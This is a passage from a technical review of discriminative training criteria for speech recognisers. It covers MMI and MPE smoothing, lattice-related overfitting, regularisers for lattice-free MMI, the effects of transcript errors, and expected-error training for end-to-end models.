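with $h$ between 0 and 1. This needs almost no extra programming, because the correct-transcript occupancies in MMI are the same ones that maximum likelihood uses. The program multiplies the denominator occupancies by $h$, so a state's push in each frame becomes proportional to $\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}_j(t) - h\,\gamma^{\mathrm{den}}_j(t)$.

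With the H-criterion at $h = 0.8$, Woodland and Povey's WER reached 43.7% by the fifth pass and did not rise afterward. Plain MMI had reached the same WER after two passes, but its parameters had moved further. With the H-criterion, 90% of the Gaussian means stayed within 0.1 standard deviations of their maximum likelihood values, compared with 0.25 for plain MMI.

Povey and Woodland, in *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, tried other mixtures for eight passes each:

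| Test set | h = 1.0 (plain MMI) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 subset | 44.2% | 44.0% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 1998 | 44.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 44.2% | 44.9% |

The best value of $h$ differs between the test sets, and most of the WER differences are only a few tenths of a point. In their later MPE work, Povey and Woodland concluded that the H-criterion had not lowered WER on large training sets, although it let MMI converge without over-training. Its main benefit is therefore to make results less sensitive to when training stops.

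### More smoothing where data are scarce

A fixed $h$ gives every Gaussian the same mix, although some account for thousands of frames and others for a few dozen. I-smoothing adjusts the mix for each Gaussian. In MMI training, the program computes the mean and variance of the frames that the correct transcripts assign to a Gaussian, adds $\tau$ imaginary frames with the same mean and variance, and then does the usual update.

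This is equivalent to using the H-criterion with a separate weight for each Gaussian,

$$h = \frac{\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}}{\gamma^{\mathrm{num}} + \tau},$$

where $\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}$ is now the Gaussian's total number of frames. With $\tau = 100$, a Gaussian with 2,000 frames has $h = 0.95$ and trains almost entirely on MMI. One with 50 frames has $h = 0.33$ and stays close to its likelihood estimate.

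Smoothing also weakens as the training set grows. Povey and Woodland's 68-hour training set has about 24 million frames for 74,000 Gaussians, or about 330 frames per Gaussian. With $\tau = 200$, their setting for MMI, a Gaussian with that many frames has $h = 0.62$. Their 265-hour set has about 970 frames per Gaussian, which raises $h$ to 0.83. I-smoothing lowered the test WER of MMI from 44.3% to 43.8% with the smaller set and from 41.8% to 41.4% with the larger one.

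MPE needs a slightly different procedure because its positive statistics come from every transcript with above-average accuracy, not just the correct one. The program therefore collects ordinary likelihood statistics separately and adds $\tau$ frames' worth of them. MPE occupancies are typically well below one, so Povey and Woodland estimate that $\tau = 50$ smooths MPE at least as much as $\tau = 200$ smooths MMI.

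The small occupancies may also explain why MPE overfits so badly without smoothing. Frames on which the plausible transcripts are about equally accurate hardly count, so the update for a Gaussian may depend on a handful of frames, even if hundreds belong to it.

Povey, Gales and colleagues, in *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation*, interpret I-smoothing as a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before discriminative training. The log prior for a Gaussian is the log-likelihood of $\tau$ frames whose mean and variance equal the maximum likelihood estimates. Adding it to the MMI criterion gives the update

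$$\mu_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{\sum_t \big(\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}(t) - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}}(t)\big)\,y_t + D\mu_{\mathrm{old}} + \tau\mu_{\mathrm{ML}}}{\sum_t \big(\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}(t) - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}}(t)\big) + D + \tau}.$$

$D$ and $\tau$ both limit how far the mean moves, but only $\tau$ affects where training ends. When the mean stops moving, $\mu_{\mathrm{new}} = \mu_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the terms in $D$ cancel while those in $\tau$ remain. $\tau$ therefore pulls the model toward a nearly fixed point, much as a penalty for moving away from a reference model does in preference optimization.

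The choice of centre for the prior can matter as well, because with little data even the maximum likelihood estimate is unreliable. Povey and colleagues started from an MPE-trained recogniser for broadcast news with a WER of 15.0% and built separate versions for male and female speakers. Ordinary I-smoothing, centred on likelihood estimates for each gender, gave 14.8%. Centring the prior on a blend of those estimates and the existing recogniser gave 14.5%. The difference is small, but it suggests that a good discriminatively trained model can be a better centre than a likelihood estimate from limited data.

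### Training too long on old lattices

The usual explanation for these failures is that the model becomes too specialised to its training data. *Approximations to the MMI criterion and their effect on lattice-based MMI* (Wegmann, 2010) found another cause by training for much longer than usual. The experiment used 66 hours of read newspaper text and a small recogniser with 1,500 Gaussians. Over 100 passes of MMI with fixed lattices, the criterion rose steadily, while the WER fell, levelled off and then rose substantially. Over 100 passes of maximum likelihood training, the WER settled at 17.7%.

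A new lattice approximates the full denominator well, but training also changes the scores of transcripts the lattice omits. Suppose the correct transcript has a posterior of 0.9, one competitor in the lattice has almost all the rest, and an omitted transcript has a thousandth of the correct one's weight. Relative to the correct transcript, training then lowers the competitor's scaled log score by 2 and raises the omitted transcript's by 8. The correct transcript's posterior rises to 0.985 when computed from the lattice alone, but falls to 0.25 when the omitted transcript is included.

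When Wegmann made new lattices before every pass, the word error rate behaved much as it did in maximum likelihood training, with no sign of overfitting. Woodland and Povey had found no benefit from new lattices, but they made theirs after a single pass, when the old ones were probably still accurate.

Wegmann's recogniser had about 16,000 frames per Gaussian, roughly 50 times as many as Povey and Woodland's 68-hour system. Ordinary overfitting was unlikely with so much data, so the experiment isolates the damage from old lattices. It does not show how much old lattices contributed to the failure of unsmoothed MPE, because Povey and Woodland trained for only eight passes and had far less data per parameter.

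### Runaway silence and missing paths

Neural recognisers can fail sooner, because even a newly generated lattice omits most of the network's outputs. According to *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, the largest practical lattices include only about 3% of the HMM states. Silence, for example, occurs often in the alignments of the correct transcripts but is frequently missing from the denominator lattices.

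Normally, the MMI gradient for a state shrinks as the network scores that state higher, because the state's denominator occupancy rises. If the lattice has no silence at a frame labelled silence, silence's denominator occupancy is zero and the gradient stays at $\kappa$, however high the score is. On speech frames where the lattice also lacks silence, nothing lowers the silence score. So the network classifies more and more frames as silence, and the recogniser starts to delete words.

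Su and colleagues added the missing paths by placing a silence arc beside each word arc, between the same two nodes. Without these arcs, the network overfitted severely within the first pass when trained on 300 hours of speech with a fairly high learning rate. With them, the WER fell substantially in the first pass and then remained fairly stable.

Veselý and colleagues found a more general version of the problem on 110 hours of speech. MMI started to overfit after two passes, and they traced anomalous gradients to utterances whose correct transcript was missing from the lattice. Of the affected frames, 78% were in stretches of less than half a second. The gradients in these frames are unusually large because the denominator occupancy of the correct state is zero.

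Veselý and colleagues consider it reasonable to add the correct path, as Povey and Woodland did, if the decoder discarded it by mistake. But the path may also be missing because the audio fits the model poorly or the transcriber made an error. They therefore used frame rejection, which excludes from the gradient all frames where the correct path is missing. This removed 2.5% of the training data, and training then stayed stable for eight passes. Nearly all the reduction in errors was on calls from the CallHome corpus, which differed more from the training data than the other test calls did.

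### Smoothing neural networks with frame labels

Neural networks have no Gaussian means to which a program could add imaginary frames. Su and colleagues instead combined the sequence criterion with cross-entropy training on frame labels, a method they called F-smoothing. Written as losses to minimise, the objective is

$$J = (1-H)\,J_{\mathrm{CE}} + H\,J_{\mathrm{SEQ}}.$$

The textbook chapter recommends ratios of cross-entropy to sequence loss from 1:4 to 1:10, or $H$ from 0.80 to 0.91. The MMI gradient includes the factor $\kappa$, which is about a tenth. If the implementation keeps this factor (some absorb it into the learning rate), the two losses have about equal weight in each frame at a ratio of 1:10.

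Cross-entropy also acts on the outputs a lattice omits. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.3 in a speech frame, the cross-entropy term pushes silence down by 0.3 times the term's weight, even if the lattice has no silence there. This may be why Su and colleagues could prevent runaway models with either F-smoothing or the extra silence arcs.

In Switchboard experiments, F-smoothing lowered the word error rate by 0.6 points. It also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, the rate has to be small, because sequence training typically starts from an already good network and large updates can quickly make it worse. The textbook chapter suggests a rate close to the one used in the final stage of cross-entropy training. Veselý and colleagues used a constant rate and gained nothing by reducing it during training.

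The frame labels can also save computation. Sainath, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Annealed f-Smoothing as a Mechanism to Speed up Neural Network Training*, mixed cross-entropy with sMBR to shorten training. Their best schedule for combining the two reduced the total number of steps in the cross-entropy and sequence stages by up to 25%, with almost no loss in WER. Presumably, some of the learning that normally happens in the cross-entropy stage can take place during sequence training instead.

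According to the textbook chapter, sparse lattices are probably not the only cause of overfitting. It also notes that there are far more possible sequences than frames, so the distribution of sequences in the training set is more likely to differ from that in new speech. The chapter reports that the sequence criterion improved while the network's accuracy on single frames dropped sharply. Lattice-free MMI partly tests whether overfitting has other causes, because it doesn't use sparse lattices.

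### Regularisers without lattices

Lattice-free MMI still overfitted. *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* describes three regularisers, additions to training that limit overfitting:

- **Cross-entropy branch:** the network has a second output layer, with its own last hidden layer, which trains on frame labels. Its loss has a weight of 0.1, and engineers can discard the branch after training.
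- **Output penalty:** the objective loses $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\|y\|^2$ in each frame, where $y$ is now the vector of network outputs and $c = 0.0005$.
- **Leaky HMM:** in every frame, the model can jump from any state to any other with a small probability, so it gradually forgets the earlier phones.

The researchers tested every combination on 300 hours of Switchboard:

| Regularisers | WER |
|---|---|
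| None | 16.8% |
| Leaky HMM | 16.4% |
| Cross-entropy branch | 15.9% |
| Output penalty | 15.9% |
| Output penalty and leaky HMM | 15.8% |
| Cross-entropy branch and leaky HMM | 15.7% |
| Cross-entropy branch and output penalty | 15.7% |
| All three | 15.6% |

The table does not support the paper's description of the gains as largely additive. Used separately, the three regularisers lower the WER by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 points, a sum of 2.2, but together they lower it by 1.2. The cross-entropy branch and the output penalty each provide three-quarters of that 1.2-point gain on their own, so these two seem to correct much the same problem.

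Regularisation also accounts for much of the method's success. Without it, the network's result was 16.8%, about the same as the lattice-based sMBR system's 16.9%, although the two networks had different designs.

The effect of the output penalty is surprising because the textbook chapter reports that ordinary L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise the absolute values and squares of the network's weights, do not help. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since the chapter gives no figures and concerns training with lattices. Penalising the outputs could plausibly work better because the outputs can drift without affecting the MMI criterion, and a penalty on the weights limits this drift only indirectly. The drift is possible because every path through the denominator graph uses exactly one state per frame, so adding the same constant to all the outputs in a frame leaves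 the criterion unchanged.

The penalty is also small. It pulls an output of 10 towards zero with a gradient of 0.005, while the MMI gradient on an output can reach 1. The penalty should therefore matter mainly where the MMI gradient stays close to zero for long periods, as it does for this kind of drift and for states that rarely compete.

### When the transcripts are wrong

Smoothing limits how far a model departs from its likelihood estimates, but it does not detect errors in the reference transcripts. Wang, Gales and Woodland (2007), in *Unsupervised Training for Mandarin Broadcast News and Conversation Transcription*, measured the effect of such errors. They added about 317 hours of Mandarin broadcasts to a training set of 185 hours, once with manual transcripts and once with transcripts from their own recogniser. The recogniser got about 12% of characters wrong on test recordings of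 news and 25% on broadcast conversations. The table gives the fall in character error rate from the extra data. For the automatic transcripts, it uses the better of two runs, one with a filter for low-confidence segments and one without.

| Test speech | Criterion | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Maximum likelihood | 1.7 | 1.3 | 76% |
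| News | MMI | 1.7 | 1.0 | 59% |
| News | MPE | 2.1 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Conversations | Maximum likelihood | 3.1 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Conversations | MMI | 3.4 | 0.9 | 26% |
| Conversations | MPE | 3.5 | 0.6 | 17% |

Transcript errors removed more of the gain from extra data for both discriminative criteria than for maximum likelihood, especially on conversations. MPE kept a smaller share of the gain than MMI, although Povey and Woodland had described MPE as less affected by outliers. MPE still had the lowest error rate in every condition.

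Wrong words in the automatic transcripts are only part of the explanation. These transcripts also resemble the competing hypotheses, because similar recognisers produce both. On the news recordings, the best path in the denominator lattice differed from the manual transcript in 22.2% of characters, but from the automatic one in 17.9%. After Wang and colleagues removed low-confidence segments, the difference from the automatic transcript fell to 14.0%. Filtering therefore removes errors, but also many of the disagreements from which discriminative training learns. On conversations, filtering had no consistent effect.

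Lattice-free MMI may be even more sensitive to transcription errors than the older methods, according to early results from its developers. On recordings of meetings, filtering out badly transcribed utterances increased its advantage over those methods.

In *Semi-supervised Maximum Mutual Information Training of Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Manohar, Povey and Khudanpur tried to make the training criterion account for uncertainty about the transcripts. They had 100 hours of transcribed telephone speech and 250 hours without transcripts. sMBR training on the transcribed speech alone gave a WER of 28.5%. Adding the rest with automatic transcripts raised the WER to 28.8%, even at a tenth of the learning rate, whereas the true transcripts would have lowered it to 27.5%.

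For the untranscribed speech, they replaced the single automatic transcript with every transcript in the lattice and maximised

$$F = \sum_w P_\kappa(w)\,\log P_\kappa(w).$$

This is the MMI criterion averaged over the possible transcripts, each weighted by its posterior. Its gradient with respect to the score of $w$ is $\kappa P_\kappa(w)\big(\log P_\kappa(w) - F\big)$, which has the form of the MPE gradient with log probability in place of accuracy. If two transcripts have posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient for the more probable one is $0.10\kappa$, compared with $0.40\kappa$ if MMI treated it as correct. If both posteriors are 0.5, the gradient is zero for both transcripts.

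The new criterion lowered the WER to 28.1%, achieving 37% of the improvement available from true transcripts. On the development set, the gain was only 0.1 points. The method does not protect against confident mistakes, because it still raises the probability of a wrong transcript whose posterior is above one half.

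## Speech experiments on frame, phone and sentence credit

Training a recogniser on whole utterances usually gave a lower error rate than training it frame by frame. It mattered much less whether the criterion counted correct sentences, words, phones or states. That choice typically changed the word error rate by a few tenths of a point, and studies ranked the criteria differently.

### Frames with and without context

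Frame discrimination is the closest equivalent of cross-entropy training for Gaussian models. Its denominator includes every Gaussian in every frame and weights each state by how often it occurs in the training data. If each frame has a fixed label, the criterion equals the log posterior of the labelled states plus a constant, so maximizing it is the same as cross-entropy training.

In *Frame Discrimination Training of HMMs for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1999), Povey and Woodland tested frame discrimination on read business news, with 66 hours of training speech. For their largest model, it reduced errors by 3.3% relative to maximum likelihood on one test set and 1.1% on the other. Earlier MMI training of a comparable model had reduced errors by 0.6% on the first and increased them by 1.2% on the second, so crediting frames in isolation seemed to work better than crediting whole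 sentences.

Two years later, Povey and Woodland trained the same models with an improved version of MMI, and the ranking reversed. The average WER on the two test sets was 9.10% for MMI, 9.42% for frame discrimination and 9.63% for maximum likelihood. When they removed acoustic scaling and trained with a bigram language model instead of a unigram one, the MMI average rose to 9.42%, the same as for frame discrimination. The advantage of sentence-level credit on this task therefore depended on giving the competitors enough weight.

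### Credit for each arc

Under MPE and its relatives, an arc's credit is its posterior times the average accuracy of the paths through it minus the average accuracy of all paths in the lattice, with the subtraction done first. Another forward and backward pass computes these averages, and each node stores the average accuracy of the partial paths that reach it.

Suppose the speaker said "I have it very often" and the lattice is the earlier one, I → {have | move} → it → {very | veal} → {often | fine | fast}, with the same arc weights. "Have" has a posterior of 3/4, so partial paths average 2.75 correct words before "very". "Very" adds 1 and the last word adds 2/3 on average, so full paths through "very" average 4.42 correct words, compared with 4.08 for the whole lattice. The credit for "very" is the difference, 0.33, multiplied by the posterior of "very", 2/3, which gives +0.22.

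The table compares this with the other criteria, leaving out the factor $\kappa$. MCE has slope 1 and includes all competitors.

| Word | Posterior | MMI | Expected word accuracy | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.08 |
| move | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| very | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| veal | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| often | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
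| fine | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| fast | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Because shared words cancel out, even MMI and MCE give credit to individual words, although they only distinguish right sentences from wrong ones.

An arc's credit also depends on its neighbours. Suppose the lattice contains a second copy of "it" that ends later and leads only to "veal". Paths through this copy have below-average accuracy, so MPE training lowers its score even though the word is correct.

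### Long sentences

In the example, the choice at each position is independent of the others, so a correct word with posterior $p$ receives credit $1-p$ under MMI, $p(1-p)$ under expected word accuracy, and $P(1-p)$ under MCE, where $P$ is the posterior of the whole correct transcript. Only the MCE credit depends on sentence length. If every correct word has a posterior of 0.9, then $P$ is 0.59 for five words and 0.12 for twenty. The MCE credit for each word falls from 0.059 to 0.012, while the credit stays at 0.10 under MMI and 0.09 under expected word accuracy.

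Povey and Woodland therefore object that MCE scales poorly to long sentences, the same weakness as its dependence on how the recordings are cut. They also thought it difficult to implement with lattices, but Macherey, Haferkamp and colleagues (2005) did so in *Investigations on error minimizing training criteria for discriminative training*. On large-vocabulary tasks, MCE consistently beat MMI and gained about as much as minimum word error training. Macherey later reported that MCE performed similarly to or better than both the word and the phone criterion on several corpora. McDermott, Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Discriminative Training for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition Using Minimum Classification Error*, cut word errors by 7% to 20% relative to maximum likelihood on three tasks.

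The dependence on length is real, but it evidently did not prevent MCE from working on those corpora. One could test the objection directly by cutting the same recordings into shorter and longer utterances and repeating the training.

In *Phone-Discriminating Minimum Classification Error (P-MCE) Training for Phonetic Recognition*, Fu, He and Deng kept the MCE loss but changed the unit of discrimination from the whole string to the single phone. They used TIMIT, a standard set of read sentences, and a recogniser that output phones instead of words. For a correct phone string ABC and a recognised string A′B′C′, they built three training pairs by comparing ABC with A′BC, AB′C and ABC′. Each pair differs in one phone, so the gradient acts mainly on that phone.

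| Training | Accuracy on training speech | Accuracy on test speech |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 87.60% | 72.54% |
| MCE on whole strings | 90.03% | 70.82% |
| MCE on lattices | 89.90% | 72.80% |
| MCE on single phones | 89.64% | 73.01% |
| MMI | 89.48% | 72.85% |
| MPE | 89.12% | 73.03% |

MCE on whole strings had the highest accuracy on the training speech and the lowest on the test speech. Crediting single phones raised test accuracy by 2.2 points, but MCE on lattices achieved most of that gain too, so the low test accuracy may have been largely due to too few competitors. The remaining differences are tiny for a test set of 192 utterances.

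### Rewarding words or phones

Povey and Woodland's largest comparison of sentence credit with phone credit used 265 hours of telephone speech. As in their smaller experiments, MPE worked only with smoothing.

| Training | Training speech, unigram lattices | Training speech, bigram decoding | Test WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 47.2% | 30.1% | 45.6% |
| MMI | 37.7% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
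| MMI, smoothed | 35.8% | 22.2% | 41.4% |
| MPE, smoothed | 34.4% | 23.9% | 40.8% |

MPE lowered the test WER by 4.8 points, while smoothed MMI lowered it by 4.2. The change of criterion therefore accounts for at most 0.6 points, or an eighth of the improvement. With 68 hours of speech, the difference between MPE and smoothed MMI was 0.7 points.

Povey and Woodland tried rewarding words, the unit WER counts, instead of phones on the 68-hour set. On the unigram lattices from training, the word criterion gave a WER of 25.9%, compared with 27.9% for MPE, but on new speech its WER was slightly worse, at 43.3% compared with 43.1%. They conclude that the word criterion fits the training data better but doesn't improve results on the test set.

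However, most of the difference in fit comes from smoothing, because the word criterion had $\tau = 25$ and MPE had $\tau = 50$. With $\tau = 25$ for both, the training WERs were 25.9% and 26.2%, and the test WERs were still 43.3% and 43.1%. The test set has about three hours of speech, perhaps 30,000 words, so the 0.2-point difference is about 60 words. Using phones in context as the unit made no clear difference either, with a test WER of 43.4% compared with 43.3% for ordinary phones at the same smoothing.

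In a later experiment, a training criterion that counts word errors did better than sMBR, which counts frame errors (Shannon, 2017, *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*). To avoid aligning every transcript in the lattice with the correct one, Shannon sampled 100 paths from the lattice for each utterance, lowered the scores of paths with more errors than the sample average, and raised the others. On 65,000 requests to Google Home, the WER was 6.2% with the word criterion and 6.6% with sMBR. On voice search, the word criterion reduced errors by 3% to 6% on each of four test sets.

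There are usually fewer word errors than frame errors, so the word criterion produces smaller gradients. On Google Home, Shannon used a learning rate five times as large for the word criterion as for sMBR, and confirmed that the larger rate made sMBR worse. The voice search comparison is less reliable because it used the same rate for both criteria, and a smaller rate might have helped sMBR.

Shannon's results do not contradict Povey and Woodland's, because the two experiments compared different pairs of units. Shannon's gain may also come from dropping the fixed alignment. Under sMBR, a transcript with the right words loses credit if its word boundaries differ from those in the alignment, while the number of word errors does not depend on timing.

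### Neural networks and a better baseline

Veselý and colleagues compared four sequence criteria on 300 hours of Switchboard. All four runs started from the same cross-entropy network and used lattices from that network.

| Training | WER, 2000 test set | WER, 2001 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| MMI | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Boosted MMI | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| MPE | 18.5% | 18.2% |
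| sMBR | 18.4% | 18.0% |

Every sequence criterion beat cross-entropy by at least 1.2 points, and the best and worst sequence criteria were only 0.4 points apart. The criteria rank in the same order on both test sets, which makes it less likely that the order is due to chance in the test recordings. It could still be due to chance in training, because each row comes from a single trained network.

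Part of sequence training's gain over cross-entropy came from better frame labels, which the network itself generated. In the control experiment on 110 hours of speech, repeating cross-entropy training with these labels produced about half of the improvement from MMI.

If the same proportion held on 300 hours, better labels would account for about 0.6 points, leaving gains of 0.6 points from MMI and 1.0 from sMBR. The differences between the criteria would then be a larger share of the gain from sequence training itself. In Su and colleagues' experiments, MMI training reduced errors by 11% to 15% on test speech that matched the training data, including a 4% to 7% reduction from the new labels alone.

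### Disagreements over the best criterion

Su and colleagues gained more from MMI than from boosted MMI or sMBR, while Veselý and colleagues found the reverse order on nearly the same training data. Veselý and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that favoured sMBR and one that found MMI better than MPE. Zheng and Stolcke (2005), in *Improved discriminative training using phone lattices*, used Gaussian models and replaced MPE with minimum phone frame error, which counts phone errors frame by frame. They report a "small but consistent win" in several applications.

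In *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization for Sequence Training of Deep Neural Networks*, McDermott, Heigold and colleagues at Google ran the comparison on four languages, with about 25 hours of test speech for each. Frame rejection here means leaving out frames where the correct path has almost no weight in the denominator.

| Training speech | Cross-entropy | MMI | MMI with frame rejection | sMBR |
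|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic, 60 hours, read aloud | 13.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| English, 3,000 hours, human transcripts | 11.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| Russian, 20,000 hours, automatic transcripts | 24.8% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| French, 20,000 hours, automatic transcripts | 13.6% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 12.6% |

sMBR had the lowest error rate only on English. An engineer who tested only plain MMI and sMBR on that corpus would have found a 1.3-point advantage for sMBR and might have credited it to the smaller unit. Frame rejection removes all but 0.1 points of that advantage without changing the unit. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the human transcripts contained errors from which sMBR and frame rejection both protect the model. The automatic transcripts had already passed a strict confidence filter, so frame rejection had little left to remove.

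A comparison on one corpus can therefore show that one complete recipe beat another there, but not that the unit of credit was the reason. Changing the criterion also changes the best learning rate, the amount of smoothing needed and the effect of bad transcripts. Several of these have larger effects than the differences between criteria. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* likewise concludes that the choice of criterion is not critical, and recommends MMI to anyone writing a program from scratch because it is the easiest to implement. The general advantage of sequence training is much better supported, because it recurs across languages, model types and research groups, even though some individual runs failed.

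### State credit without lattices

The largest reversal came from removing the lattices. In Switchboard experiments by Michel and colleagues, sMBR led MMI by 0.4 points with lattices but trailed it by 0.1 points without them.

Weng and Yu (2018), in *A Comparison of Lattice-Free Discriminative Training Criteria*, found a much wider gap when they trained networks from a random start on 300 hours of Switchboard. The WER was 14.2% with MMI, 13.6% with boosted MMI and 15.8% with sMBR. The sMBR result also took a lot of tuning. The WER with sMBR was 23.9% under the settings that worked for MMI, apart from a reduced reward for silence.

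Two of the changes that helped concern how sMBR counts frames. MMI training allowed each state to occur up to five frames from its position in the original alignment, but sMBR worked best with no such tolerance. The, second change was to reduce the credit for correct silence frames. With full credit, training diverged after a few dozen iterations. With a thousandth of the credit, the network learned silence badly and the recogniser inserted too many words. The best value was 0.013. Michel and colleagues varied the silence credit over a similar range, starting from a cross-entropy network, and it made almost no difference.

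Weng and Yu leave the cause of the gap to future work, but the credit formulas suggest one. Their network has 5,994 outputs, so at a random start the correct state in a frame may have a posterior $p$ of around 1/6,000. If frames were independent, its credit would be $1-p$, or almost 1, under MMI, but $p(1-p)$, or about 0.00017, under sMBR. Expected accuracy therefore gives very little signal until the model is fairly good. This would explain why sMBR needed twelve passes through the data while MMI needed four, and why the gap was only 0.1 points when Michel and colleagues started from a trained network. It also fits the earlier result that a round of sMBR on lattices improved a network already trained with lattice-free MMI.

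## Experiments with recognisers that write text token by token

Most of the recognisers described so far score a word using only the few words or phones before it, so one lattice can hold billions of transcripts. The end-to-end recognisers of the late 2010s dropped that limit, which made them much more like language models.

In an attention-based encoder-decoder, an encoder network turns the audio $x$ into a sequence of vectors. A decoder network then writes the transcript one token at a time, using a weighted summary of those vectors and all the tokens it has already written:

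$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_u P(y_u \mid y_1, \dots, y_{u-1}, x).$$

This formula is the same as a language model's, with audio in place of the prompt. A transducer, the other main type, moves through the audio and at each step outputs either a token or a blank, which adds nothing to the text. Many placements of the blanks give the same text, so a transcript's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those placements. In the usual design, the next token also depends on every earlier one.

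As with language models, MMI on its own adds nothing here, because it is the same as ordinary likelihood training unless the criterion includes an external language model (*End-to-End Speech Recognition*, 2023). To go beyond likelihood training, researchers can add such a model, as Michel did, or count errors, as in MWER.

### The loss of path merging

A lattice decoder merges partial transcripts once their earlier words no longer affect what follows. In these networks every earlier word affects later predictions, so each partial transcript needs its own computation. The decoder therefore uses beam search, repeatedly extending a handful of partial transcripts by one token and keeping the best few. The finished transcripts form an N-best list, which replaces the lattice in training.

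*Less Is More* (Prabhavalkar, He and colleagues, 2020) found that a transducer with access to only the last four word pieces matched the full-context model on voice search, with a word error rate of 6.0%, and did slightly better on a harder set of longer requests, at 7.2% compared with 7.4%. Path merging also improved the set of candidates. On voice search, the best transcript the decoder had found contained 1.3% errors, compared with 1.7% without merging. The audio presumably determines most of the words, so the recogniser needs little earlier text, whereas a language model could hardly write an essay while seeing only the last four tokens.

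Wynands, Michel and colleagues (2021) report in *Efficient Sequence Training of Attention Models using Approximative Recombination* that training lists usually have only two to eight competitors, far fewer than a lattice holds. However, a much larger set helped only a little, even in Michel's short-memory network, where merging was almost exact.

*Lattice-Free Sequence Discriminative Training for Phoneme-Based Neural Transducers* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares training on a short list of hypotheses with training on the full set of phone sequences. The transducer had a limited memory, so the researchers could sum over all phone sequences exactly. They used 960 hours of audiobooks. On the harder test set, the WER was 4.6% after likelihood training. MMI over all sequences lowered it to 4.3%, as did two expected-error criteria over nearly all sequences. Minimising expected phone errors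 over just four hypotheses lowered it to 4.1%. On the easier test set, the WER was 2.1% with every method.

The list and the exact sums differ in how they measure errors as well as in the number of competitors. With a list, a program can align each hypothesis with the correct transcript and count its errors properly, whereas the exact sums required a cruder comparison, position by position or segment by segment. A pass over the data with the list took 141 hours, 111 of them for decoding, compared with 43 hours for MMI.

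### Expected errors over a short list

Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be the transcripts on the list and $W_i$ the number of word errors in $y_i$. The MWER loss for one utterance is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{P}_i\,\big(W_i - \bar{W}\big), \qquad \hat{P}_i = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)}.$$

The probabilities $\hat{P}_i$ are renormalised to sum to one over the list, and the baseline $\bar{W}$ is the plain average of the error counts. With a fixed list, the baseline shifts the loss by a constant and has no effect on the gradient, which is

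$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log P(y_i \mid x)} = \hat{P}_i\,\big(W_i - \hat{W}\big), \qquad \hat{W} = \sum_j \hat{P}_j W_j.$$

This is the MPE gradient with errors in place of accuracy. Suppose the speaker said "I have it very often" and beam search returns four transcripts. The last column is the negative of the gradient, so a positive number means that training raises the transcript's probability.

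| Transcript | Probability | Renormalised | Errors | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I move it very often | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.075 |
| I have it very often | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.255 |
| I move it often | 0.09 | 0.15 | 2 | −0.173 |
| I have it very fine | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.008 |

The expected number of errors is 0.85. "I move it very often" is more than three times as probable as "I move it often", but "I move it often" gets the strongest downward push because its error count is much further above the average.

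In a lattice, "very" could be a single arc with a total push of about +0.17. The token-by-token network predicts "very" separately after "I have it" and after "I move it". These two predictions share parameters but receive separate gradients.

The four transcripts have a total probability of 0.60, and the loss does not depend on how the model distributes the other 0.40. If all four probabilities fell to a tenth of their values, the renormalised probabilities would stay the same, and so would the loss. DPO has the same weakness because it constrains only the difference between the log-probabilities of two outputs.

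With a list of two, the resemblance to preference training is closer still. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

$$L = (W_1 - W_2)\;\sigma\big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big),$$

which is the MCE sigmoid multiplied by the difference in errors. The two transcripts amount to a preference pair from the current model, with an error count to decide the winner. Neither has to be correct, and if they have equally many errors, the gradient is zero. Unlike DPO, this loss has no reference model, and its gradient grows with the difference in quality.

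*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, a 2026 paper that treats MWER as a policy gradient, leaves the weight $\hat{P}_i$ out of the loss. It multiplies each log probability by the hypothesis's error rate minus the list's average. Equal weights are right for random samples, because probable outputs turn up more often, but a beam-search list includes each transcript only once, whatever its probability. In the example, equal weights would make the pushes proportional to 0, +1, −1 and 0, so the model's top choice, which is wrong, would get no push.

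### Samples and N-best lists

The early experiments used samples. Graves and Jaitly (2014), in *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to minimise the expected value of an arbitrary transcription loss, such as WER. Their network used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which labels each frame with a text symbol or a blank, independently of the other frames' labels, so samples are easy to draw one frame at a time. On read newspaper text, the WER was 27.3% with no dictionary or language model and 8.2% with a trigram model.

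In Shannon's method of sampling paths from lattices, the network and lattice computations took most of the time, so a step with 100 samples took about as long as an sMBR step. The method subtracts the samples' average error from each sample's error. Because that average includes the sample itself, the gradient estimate is too small, and Shannon multiplies it by $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The correction is about 1% for 100 samples and 33% for four.

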